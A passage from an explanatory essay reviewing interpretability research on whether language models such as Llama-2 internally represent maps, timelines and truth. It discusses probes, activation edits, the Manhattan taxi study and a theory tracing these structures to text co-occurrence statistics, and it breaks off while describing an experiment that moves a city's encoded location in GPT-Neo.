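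Marcus uses "world model" in a more demanding sense. His later essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* gives the example of Alan Turing's 1949 chess program, which updated a model of the board after every move. The machine-learning paper *World Models* (2018) used the term in a similarly demanding sense. In that paper, a large network learned to predict how a simulated environment would develop, and a small controller then learned to act using the network's predictions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise says that a world model makes it possible to predict the consequences of actions.

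Skeptics aren't the only people who apply this standard. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that a network learns a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world. A probe can support the claim that a representation is compressed and abstract, but showing that it is usable requires other evidence.

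### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Coherence is easier to test in a small world whose rules are fully known. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They wrote each taxi route as an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as north or southwest. They trained transformers, the same type of network as Llama-2, to predict the next move. They trained one model only on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks.

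These models met the usual standards for having learned the city's street map. Nearly all of their predicted moves were legal, and 97 percent of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. But predicting legal moves can be easy. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, a program with no information about the board can pick columns at random and make a legal move more than 99 percent of the time.

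Vafa and colleagues therefore tested the models on pairs of partial taxi routes that share a current intersection and a destination. The valid continuations depend only on those two points, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both routes. They call this sequence compression. They also replaced some of the models' moves with random legal ones to simulate detours, and counted how many of the resulting routes were valid.

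| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of moves replaced | 75% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

A linear probe found the taxi's location in over 90 percent of cases, even in models that broke down after a few detours. Quanta Magazine wrote that performance "cratered" once Vafa and colleagues blocked 1 percent of the streets. That fairly describes the two shortest-route models, but the random-walk model's performance did not drop even when they replaced a tenth of its moves.

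They also tried to draw the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. The map had streets running in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. To check whether a few errors in the model's routes could have caused this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

The same study includes the closest thing to a coherence test of Llama-2 itself, though it uses seating puzzles rather than geography. Three people sit in three seats, and statements narrow down the possible arrangements. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3, A is in seat 1" leave the same single arrangement, so a coherent model should accept the same further statements after either. Llama-2-70B solved 77 percent of fully specified puzzles but scored only 0.08 on compression, the measure of this consistency.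 GPT-4 solved all of them and scored 0.21. The models could often solve the puzzles without treating equivalent descriptions as equivalent.

### A faithful map that the model uses badly

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides passing through it. These averages identified the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections.

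They then tested whether the model uses this information. While a taxi was at one intersection, they edited the activation to encode a different intersection next to the destination, and checked whether the model chose the move that would reach the destination from there. It did so in 93 percent of 200 test scenes, compared with 8 percent when they used random intersections and none when they made no edit. They also found a "goal compass", a set of directions in the activations that encodes the bearing of the destination. Setting the compass to a chosen bearing made the taxi follow it, typically to within about 18 degrees. Removing the compass left the moves legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

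A linear probe on the averaged activations recovers the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.988, against about 0.5 for an untrained network. But Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the model uses this layout. It could instead store which moves are legal at each intersection and where they lead. The coordinates could therefore be a by-product, even though they are almost perfectly readable and the model clearly uses some spatial information. There is less reason to assume that Llama-2 uses the coordinates a probe can recover, because its training text seldom depends on exact locations.

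The reconstructed map looked so bad because the model packs thousands of intersections into a few hundred dimensions, so their directions overlap. On a long ride that is still far from its goal, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. Such rides are rare in training, where a typical journey starts 9 moves from its destination, but the typical pair of intersections in the map test was 32 moves apart. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

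Compression is also a strict measure, because in their version a pair of routes fails if any of 30 sampled continuations fails. If two routes agreed on 99.9 percent of moves and each continuation had 40 moves, all 1,200 moves would agree only about 30 percent of the time. In the 146 pairs they inspected, the activations always encoded the correct shared intersection, but 94 of the pairs still failed the test. Moving the destination farther away, which lengthens the continuations, cut the score from 0.98 to 0.17, while the encoded intersection remained correct.

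*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) took a similar precaution when it reused the Manhattan task. Its evaluation excludes journeys that require planning farther ahead than the training routes do, so that a failure to plan isn't mistaken for a faulty map.

This evidence doesn't extend to the models trained on shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13 to 17 percent of intersections with 90 percent accuracy. Vafa and colleagues were right that a network can learn to produce excellent routes without learning much of the city. But they were wrong to infer that the random-walk model had an incoherent map because its behavior was incoherent. A faithful map inside a network also doesn't ensure reliable answers, which are what Marcus and Davis care about.

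### What a network carries over to a new task

If a model has learned how its world works, it should learn related tasks from few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into an "inductive bias probe" in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* The probe trains a network further on a small set of examples from a new task, then checks how the network generalizes to cases it hasn't seen.

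In a simple version, a counter starts on square 1 of a track with five squares. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both leave it on square 2. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network on a few labeled sequences. A network that keeps track of squares should predict the same label for any two sequences that end on the same square, and often different labels for sequences that end on different squares.

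A transformer that perfectly predicted legal moves on this track scored only 0.48 out of 1 for treating equal positions alike. A network without the earlier training scored 0.27. Earlier training didn't help with the board game Othello, where the two networks scored 0.70 and 0.71.

Their most striking example comes from physics. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits until it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

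m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The researchers searched for the formula that best described the transformer's predictions and got a different one for each sample of solar systems. One formula was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time. Excellent prediction of orbits had therefore not given the transformer a usable notion of force.

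Vafa and colleagues argue that ordinary probes can't detect this kind of failure. Many properties may be decodable from the same activations, and a probe doesn't show which ones the network will use in a new task. This applies to Llama-2, whose activations encode both a town's country and its approximate latitude. An equivalent test would be to train it on midsummer day length for towns in a few countries, then check whether its estimates for towns in other countries vary with latitude.

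A weakness of the method is that the extra training changes the network, so a poor result may mean that the training failed to use a structure that was already there. In Othello, the networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike, which Vafa and colleagues took as a sign that the networks had recovered only "enough of" the board. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal moves have similar activations. In that model, the grouping existed alongside a detailed map and made confusions between intersections less harmful.

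### Objects described in a prompt

The Manhattan and orbit models are small networks trained on one task. Two studies looked for spatial models in general-purpose language models by describing a made-up scene to them and examining their activations. A model could have memorized real geography, but it can't have memorized where the objects are in a made-up scene.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Moya and colleagues gave a small Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes recovered the spatial relation from the model's activations almost perfectly. When the researchers reduced the probe directions to three dimensions, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the sum of "above" and "right" came within about 7 degrees of the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". In the full activation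 space that angle was 67 degrees, so the neat geometry describes only a small part of what the activations contain.

They also added these directions to the activation just before the model answered where an object was. The answer changed to the intended relation in 74 percent of cases, with rates ranging from 100 percent for "above", "below" and "left" to 5 percent for "behind". This shows that the directions affect the output, but perhaps only by making a word such as "above" more likely. A stronger test would move the cup above the lamp and check whether the model also answers that the lamp is below the cup. The study covers only objects in fixed positions.

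An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, gave models tasks that required more inference. In one kind of task, the model had to combine several relations to work out the relative position of two objects that the text never compares directly. In another, it had to keep track of which way someone was facing after several turns. In a third, it had to follow instructions to move, rotate or reflect a point and give the final coordinates. They tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B in English, Chinese and Arabic, and required the models to answer without writing out any reasoning.

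| Task, in English | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Best probe R², Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Best probe R², Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining relations | 49% | 0.37 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Facing direction | 28% | about 0 | 2% | about 0 |
| Following instructions | 62% | 0.40 | 2% | 0.39 |

The two models have almost the same probe scores, but one answers about half of the questions on relations correctly, while Llama-3 answers almost none correctly. Llama-3's accuracy is far below chance for multiple-choice questions, so it probably failed to answer in the required format. Whatever the cause, the probe scores did not predict the difference.

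Spatial information peaked in the middle layers and faded before the output. In the instruction task, replacing middle-layer activations with those for a different position shifted the answers accordingly, so the model uses some of this information. But the features that mattered for one kind of task overlapped by only 12 to 18 percent with those for another. A single map that served all three kinds of task would be closer to what Marcus has in mind. An and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may help by letting a model write its intermediate positions in the text instead of holding them in its activations.

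## Why training on text produces these linear structures

Llama-2 learned from text alone, so the information a probe uses to recover latitudes and dates must come from patterns in how people write. Karkada and colleagues worked out an explanation for why a weighted sum is enough to recover them, which they prove for word embeddings and then compare with language models. They start by observing that how often two places or two years appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are.

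### From distances to waves

Give every word on a map or timeline a coordinate, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The central assumption is then

P_ij = P_i × P_j × C(distance between x_i and x_j)

Here P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the individual words, and x_i and x_j are their coordinates. If the words were unrelated, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. The function C gives the factor by which P_ij differs from that product, and it depends only on the distance between the coordinates. So C should be the same for 1912 and 1915 as for 1812 and 1815. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because shifting both coordinates by the same amount doesn't change C.

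The next step is a large table, M, with a row and a column for every word:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

An entry in M is 0 for a pair of words that co-occurs as often as chance predicts, and (3 − 1)/2 = 1 for a pair that co-occurs three times as often. Algorithms such as Word2Vec approximately compress this table by choosing word vectors so that the dot product of any two is close to that pair's entry.

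The numbers in the vectors come from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern, with one value per word, that multiplication by M returns unchanged except for a constant factor, the eigenvalue. In symbols,

W_iμ = Φ_iμ × √|λ_μ|

where W_iμ is the μth number in word i's vector, Φ_iμ is the value of the μth pattern at that word, and λ_μ is the pattern's eigenvalue. A vector of 300 numbers keeps the 300 strongest patterns and drops the rest.

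A table M for the four seasons is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose its entries are 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighboring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. M then has four patterns.

| Pattern | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Slow wave | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slow wave, shifted | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Fast wave | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

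The constant pattern is the same for every season, so it doesn't distinguish them, and the fast wave has zero strength. That leaves the two slow waves, which place spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). These points, computed from a table that contains only counts, are evenly spaced on a circle in calendar order.

Karkada and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any number of words evenly spaced around a loop, whatever the function C looks like. The patterns are always sine and cosine waves. The slow ones are normally the strongest, because neighboring words have similar values on a slow wave and reinforce each other, while on a fast wave they cancel out. If co-occurrence fades exponentially with distance, the size of the nth wave is

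a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ is the distance over which the fading happens. With σ = 1, the third wave has about an eighth of the variance of the first. A timeline with two ends has similar waves at slightly different frequencies, and on a map the waves run in two dimensions.

### Adding the waves up

A probe receives the waves and has to return the coordinate. On a loop it can do this with a formula from the early nineteenth century, the Fourier series of x:

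x = (2/π) × [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …]

Only sine waves appear in it, because a cosine wave has the same value at x and −x and so doesn't help distinguish left from right.

The nth sine wave accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variance of x. The first therefore accounts for 61 percent, the second for 15 and the third for 7. The first three together account for 83 percent and the first ten for 94, though the estimates for single points are less regular.

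| True x | One wave | Three waves | Ten waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the remaining error is near the ends. On a loop, x = 1 and x = −1 are the same point, so every wave has the same value at both, and the probe's best prediction there is 0.

For the general case, Karkada and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of the best linear probe:

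ε² ≤ (6/π²) / ((r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2)

The left side, ε², is 1 − R², the share of variance that the probe does not explain. On the right, r is the number of principal components available to the probe, D is the number of dimensions (1 for a timeline, 2 for a map), and V is a constant (2 for a timeline, π for a map). When r is large, halving the limit takes twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. For an ideal two-dimensional grid without edges, 100 components guarantee an R² of at least 0.88.

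Position can be much easier to recover linearly on a timeline with two ends than on a loop. The timeline's slowest wave completes between half a cycle and one full cycle from the first year to the last, depending on how quickly co-occurrence fades as years get further apart. In the half-cycle limit, the wave rises throughout, so it alone orders the years perfectly and accounts for about 99 percent of their variance.

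Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes on a few principal components, and thought the later components help convert the model's own coordinates into degrees. In the wave account, those components instead hold finer detail about position.

### How well real text fits

To test the assumption, Karkada and colleagues counted how often words occurred within 16 words of each other in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles. For both months and years, the excess co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially with the interval between them, as the formulas require. Word embeddings built from the counts had the predicted shapes, a loop for the months and an open, rippled curve for the years from 1700 to 2020. The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, had the same shapes. As a probe for the years from 1900 to 2020 used more components of the word embeddings, its error also fell at about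 the predicted rate.

The fit isn't perfect. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years are unlike any others. "May" sits in the wrong place in word embeddings because it is also a verb. The theory correctly predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute sizes, because it assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, while the real table has about as many negative as positive ones.

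For geography, the test covers the 48 contiguous American states. Because the states are not evenly spaced, no simple formula gives the patterns, so Karkada and colleagues computed them numerically from a table in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centers. The strongest patterns vary slowly across the country. Much the same patterns appear in Wikipedia embeddings, in a text-embedding model called EmbeddingGemma and in Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers had to skip the strongest component, which separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the rest.

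Agreement on 48 states doesn't fully explain Llama-2's world map. The states share a language, a press and a government, so little besides distance affects which ones are mentioned together. Across the world, borders may matter more. If people mention Lille more often with Marseille, 800 kilometers away, than with Brussels, 100 kilometers away, then co-occurrence doesn't depend on distance alone and the symmetry fails. The strongest patterns would then separate countries, and only weaker ones would order places smoothly, which is closer to what Barenholtz measured in Llama-2-7B.

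### A circle that survives the loss of its own data

Karkada and colleagues set every co-occurrence between different months to zero in M, so the table no longer held any direct information about which months are close. They then built embeddings of 1,000 numbers per word from the remaining entries. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their vectors nearly matched the original values of the erased entries.

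The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and for "beach" it is the other way around. To describe this, Karkada and colleagues give each word i a favorite time of year, t_i, and let its frequency vary with the season t:

P(i at time t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is positive near the word's favorite season and negative far from it. Thousands of words follow the seasons to some extent, and all of them contribute to the same slow waves. Erasing the months' own entries changes 144 numbers in a table of 625 million, which is far too few to disturb patterns that so many words share.

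Ten well-chosen seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which are not tied to seasons, did not restore it.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of network, an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a smaller list of numbers and then reconstructs it. The input recorded which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. When the autoencoder could use 1,000 numbers, it arranged the months in a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" next to the months they go with. This saves space because a passage that contains "December" probably contains "Christmas" too, and overlapping directions let one word help to reconstruct the other.

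Their smaller experiments suggest that the circle depends on this pressure to save space. An autoencoder trained on 12 artificial features correlated in a cycle learned a circle when it had fewer than 6 internal numbers. With 6 to 10, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with 12, it gave each feature its own direction and the circle disappeared. A language model is under the same pressure because it must fit far more features than it has numbers in an activation.

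### Curved shapes and straight readings

If the theory is right, a timeline in activation space is a curve, even though a linear probe can recover dates from it. Suppose each year has the activation (x, x²), with x running from −1 to 1. The first number gives the date exactly, but the years lie on a parabola. Editing an activation along the probe's direction can therefore move it off the curve. Moving the earliest year, (−1, 1), to the middle of the timeline this way produces (0, 1), which the probe decodes as the middle year, although that year's activation is (0, 0).

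The near-equal scores of linear and nonlinear probes on Llama-2 don't show that places and dates lie along straight lines, because a curve made of enough waves would give the same result.

The clearest curved representations in language models are circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues, including Gurnee and Tegmark, looked for features that a single direction can't represent. They call a feature irreducible if it can't be split into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. They suggest that latitude and longitude might not form an irreducible feature, because each could vary on its own. The two coordinates of a point on a circle can't vary independently, because the first nearly determines the second.

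To search for irreducible features, Engels et al. trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Mistral 7B, used existing ones for GPT-2, and grouped features with similar directions. In both models, the days of the week and the months formed circles in calendar order. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

A circle is linear in one sense and not in another. It lies in a flat plane, so two weighted sums recover the coordinates

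(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

where α is the number of the day. But a single weighted sum of these two coordinates is always one wave around the week, and it recovers at most 66 percent of the variance in the numbers 1 to 7. So a model can represent the days perfectly while a probe for the day's number does badly.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the day's position on the circle to that of a different day and replaced the rest of the day token's activation with an average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the other day's. GPT-2 also has the circles but answers such questions with about chance accuracy, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

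Later work suggests that the model doesn't calculate by moving around these circles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers "What is six months after August?". It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the intermediate result from a months question into an ordinary addition problem, the model often output 14 and never a month. The model still uses the circle at the word "August" to identify the month.

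The space between two days also seems to have no meaning. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as they would on a continuous circle of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B. For clock times it was at most 6 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the week is represented as seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle.

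There are only seven days of the week, so they were perhaps the most likely place to find separate states, and the result may not carry over to places or years. But it suggests a possibility between a map and a list of countries. Llama-2 could have separate markers for countries or regions that are still in the right order because of the statistics of text. A probe would then recover a rough map, although a point between two markers would not represent any place.

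### Does the longitude wrap around?

In Marcus's essay, Davis also objected to the world map because the longitude that Gurnee and Tegmark decoded runs in a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no sign that the two ends meet. Fiji lies at about 178° E and Samoa at about 172° W, so they are 10 degrees apart, but their longitudes as plain numbers differ by 350. A model that understood the globe would presumably place them close together.

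The straight line comes from the probe, however. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted it to longitudes as plain numbers, and a weighted sum returns a plain number whatever shape the activations form. In the wave example, the representation is a perfect loop on which x = 1 and x = −1 are the same point, yet the probe fitted to it still returns numbers that climb towards 1 and then drop abruptly to −1. Its errors are concentrated around that drop. For longitude, the drop is at the 180° meridian, which runs almost entirely through ocean, so few places there could lower the score.

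Davis's observation is therefore correct but doesn't count against the model. It also doesn't follow that Llama-2's longitudes form a loop. Gurnee and Tegmark used no other target, and Karkada and colleagues treated the United States as a region with edges. A fairer test would fit two probes, one for the cosine of longitude and one for its sine, so that Fiji and Samoa have nearly the same targets. The fitting would have to exclude countries near the seam, because a probe could otherwise close the loop by assigning a position to each country's marker.

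### A small model that learns to separate true from false

Truth needs a different explanation, because counts of word pairs don't record whether a statement is true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say later that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

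Their evidence that real text behaves this way is thin. In a collection of 2,913 news articles with labeled events, 2.1 percent of the events are "certain-false", and two events from the same article are both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so "The deal was not signed" would count as a false event even in an accurate article.

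To see whether the tendency would be enough, they built an artificial language in which every text has four words: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. "France Paris Peru Lima" would be a true text. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Once a model knows the facts, working out from the first pair whether the text is true reduces its average prediction error on the last word by

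H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits, if there are very many attributes to choose from. That is a full bit when half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99 percent are.

The smallest model that learned to do this has a single layer. It adds the vectors it has stored for the subject and the attribute, which cancel out when the subject and attribute belong together. It then rescales the result to a fixed length, a standard step in language models called normalization. A simplified version with three numbers shows why both steps matter. France contributes (1, 0, 0), Paris (−1, 0, 0), Peru (0, 1, 0) and Lima (0, −1, 0), and every text also contributes (0, 0, 1).

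| Pair | Sum | Rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Peru, Lima | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| France, Lima | (1, −1, 1) | (0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |
| Peru, Paris | (−1, 1, 1) | (−0.58, 0.58, 0.58) |

Before rescaling, no linear probe can separate true from false, because the true pairs lie exactly halfway between the two false ones. After rescaling, the third number is 1 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones, so a probe can separate them using that number alone. Rescaling also makes the model's prediction of the next attribute more confident after a true pair, which is how the truth direction improves its predictions.

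Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer model with 512 subjects and 512 attributes, on data in which 99 percent of the texts were true. The model learned in two phases. It memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training texts, and predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first pair. A linear probe could separate true from false texts only after about 7,500 batches, when the ability appeared abruptly. At about the same time, the model stopped predicting the correct attribute in false texts. This order makes sense because a model can't compare a statement with facts it hasn't stored.

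Small transformers went through the same two phases when trained on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false. A result from Llama-3-8B, which had ordinary training, also fits the proposal. The model gave the correct answer in a third sentence about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones.

The experiments do not test whether a truth direction transfers between different kinds of fact, as the one in Llama-2 does from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of their English models on one kind of fact, such as where people work, and left transfer between kinds to future research. Their artificial language has only one kind of fact. They describe their mechanism as one possible route to a truth direction, and probably not the only one.

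### Explained or explained away

If these structures come from text statistics, that can seem to settle the dispute in the critics' favor. Word embeddings had already reproduced much of Llama-2's probe score, and they also have the same circles and timelines as language models.

But the theory also undermines the choice that Gurnee and Tegmark offered in 2023 between superficial statistics and a model of the world. The layout of the world is in the statistics, and a network that compresses them well will recover it. The best example is the months. A model that had only memorized which months go together would lose their order when those pairs were removed. The embeddings kept the order because they had picked up a connection to the time of year that thousands of words share. The theory therefore supplies an explanation that was missing from the ​case that models can learn about the world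 from text, which is how they do it.

The two readings lead to different predictions where text gives a distorted picture of the world. A representation that only reflects counts from the text should keep the distortions, as the word embeddings keep the kinks at the two world wars. Gemma 2 2B corrects at least one distortion. Given the word "May" alone, it places the month off the circle at every layer, but after "The month of the year is" the distortion fades from layer to layer. The theory can't explain this correction because it deals with fixed vectors, and Karkada and colleagues list the correction as an open problem. The theory also can't explain most of the gap that Barenholtz found between Llama-2's input vectors and its later activations.

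The statistics of the text explain why a truth direction is worth learning, but they don't directly provide one. In the artificial language, no single word is a sign of falsehood, since every attribute is correct in some texts and wrong in others. The one-layer model has to compare each statement with what it has memorized. But it memorizes whichever attribute most often follows a subject in training, so an error that people repeated often enough would count as true.

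## Whether the model uses the directions that probes find

Patterns in text can explain how places, dates and truth come to lie along directions in a model's activations, but later layers may ignore those directions. Suppose that an activation has two numbers, that the second is exactly a city's latitude, and that the next layer computes

output = 3 × (first number) + 0 × (second number)

A probe would recover latitude from this activation with an R² of 1, yet changing the second number would not affect the output.

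Trained networks do contain information they don't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, compared networks trained on tasks that require a grammatical property, such as the tense of a sentence or the number of its subject, with networks trained on tasks that don't. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. This held even when the researchers trained the word embeddings from scratch, so the property can't have come from pretrained embeddings. Gurnee and Tegmark cite this work when they warn that a good probe score doesn't imply that the model uses the information.

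### What counts as use

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three testable criteria for whether a language model's activations represent a property: the activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information to perform a task, and the activations can misrepresent the property by standing for the wrong value. She treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition.

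A successful probe is enough for the first criterion. To test the second, a researcher edits the activation so that probes for the property become less certain while probes for other properties give nearly the same results. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse "in an expected way". For example, a model might continue "The man with the children" with "is" at a probability of 99 percent and "are" at 1 percent. An edit that removes the information about singular and plural should make the two words about equally probable. If the model instead gives "was" 99 percent and "were" 1 percent, its output has also changed, but evidently because the edit disturbed the tense.

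To test for misrepresentation, researchers can correct an activation and check whether the model's output improves. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because an activation marks "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the activation to mark a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. The same test could show why some American towns appear in the Atlantic on Gurnee and Tegmark's map. Moving a town's encoded position to the correct one should improve Llama-2's answers about the town if the model itself misplaces it, but not if only the probe is wrong.

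*Representation in large language models* (2025), a reply to Harding, rejects two parts of this scheme. It argues that tying representation to a particular task makes it less general and so less useful for explanation. It also argues that misrepresentation doesn't belong among the criteria, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. The first objection matters for Llama-2 because each of the experiments below covers one kind of question, while Gurnee and Tegmark's claim concerns a map that would work for many kinds.

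A test of whether the model uses a direction also needs a control, because almost any large enough change to an activation makes the output worse. Harding recommends comparing each edit with random edits of the same size.

### Space and time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark looked at individual neurons for evidence that the model uses the directions that probes find. Each layer of Llama-2 contains thousands of neurons. Roughly, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the activation, passes the result through a fixed function, and adds a multiple of a second list of weights to the residual stream. The two lists of weights are the neuron's input and output directions, which researchers can compare with the direction of a probe.

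Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons with an input or output direction close to that of a place or time probe. They then computed each neuron's weighted sum for every name in their datasets and compared it with the true coordinate or date. Some neurons were fairly good probes themselves, and they responded to every type of entity in a dataset. L19.3610, neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

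"Language Models Represent Space and Time" treats a probe's score as an approximate upper limit on how well the model represents a property, because the probe learns from labels. It treats a single neuron's score as a lower limit, because a model probably spreads a property over many neurons. The paper calls the space and time neurons it found "very strong evidence" that the model has learned these features and uses them, because the neurons learned only from next-token prediction.

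The neurons that Gurnee and Tegmark found do not by themselves show that the model uses the directions. They picked these neurons, out of about 350,000 in the smallest Llama-2, using probes fitted on labels. Even a neuron that is active only for European places would correlate with latitude. And a neuron that computes something from a direction may have little effect on the output.

They therefore ran two experiments on the neurons. In the first, they fixed the value of L19.3610 at every token of a prompt such as "[title] by [creator] was written in 19". Llama-2 processes numbers digit by digit, so the next token gives the decade. They tried a range of values on one famous song, one film and one book, and in all three, changing the value could change the predicted digit.

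For comparison, they pinned neurons 0 to 8 in the same layer. This is a weak control because neurons differ in how much they add to the residual stream, and neurons that add little would have little effect whatever they encode. Neurons with an equally large output but no relation to dates would be a better comparison.

In the second experiment, they set one neuron at a time to zero while Llama-2-7B read Wikipedia articles about places and recent works of art, and recorded the tokens on which the loss rose most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the actual next token, so a rise of 2.1 means that this probability fell to about an eighth of what it was.

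| Neuron | Largest rise in loss | The ten most affected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Space, L20.7573 | 2.11 | seven climate codes, a month, two digits of temperatures |
| Space, L20.7423 | 1.97 | "Europe" five times, "Western", "Southern", "I", two digits of years |
| Time, L18.9387 | 2.25 | nine words from song or album titles, part of a name |
| Time, L19.3610 | 1.08 | seven words or marks from titles, two digits of years, part of a name |

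The climate codes Aw and Am stand for tropical savanna and tropical monsoon climates. Places with these climates lie fairly close to the equator, so one would expect this kind of damage from removing either information about latitude or a marker for the tropics. The second neuron looks even more like a marker, since a direction that only means "in Europe" would help predict "Europe" after "one of the tallest active volcanoes in".

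The time neurons are harder to interpret. Information about the year may help the model predict which single a singer released, but the neurons could also be responding to song titles in general. Only two of the ten tokens that L19.3610 affects most are digits of years, even though this neuron shifted the decade in the first experiment.

These experiments cover four neurons in the smallest Llama-2, and the pinning covers only three works. The lists show where a neuron matters most but not how much it matters overall, and Gurnee and Tegmark report no comparison neurons for them. The results suggest that Llama-2-7B uses some features related to place and date, but they don't show that it uses the latitude, longitude and year directions that the probes found.

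### Moving a city

Chen and colleagues edited the location encoded in the activations of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They first fitted a probe that estimates a city's coordinates from its activation. They then repeatedly computed and applied a small change to the activation that would move the estimate closer to a target location. Reversing the sign of each change moves the estimate away from the target.

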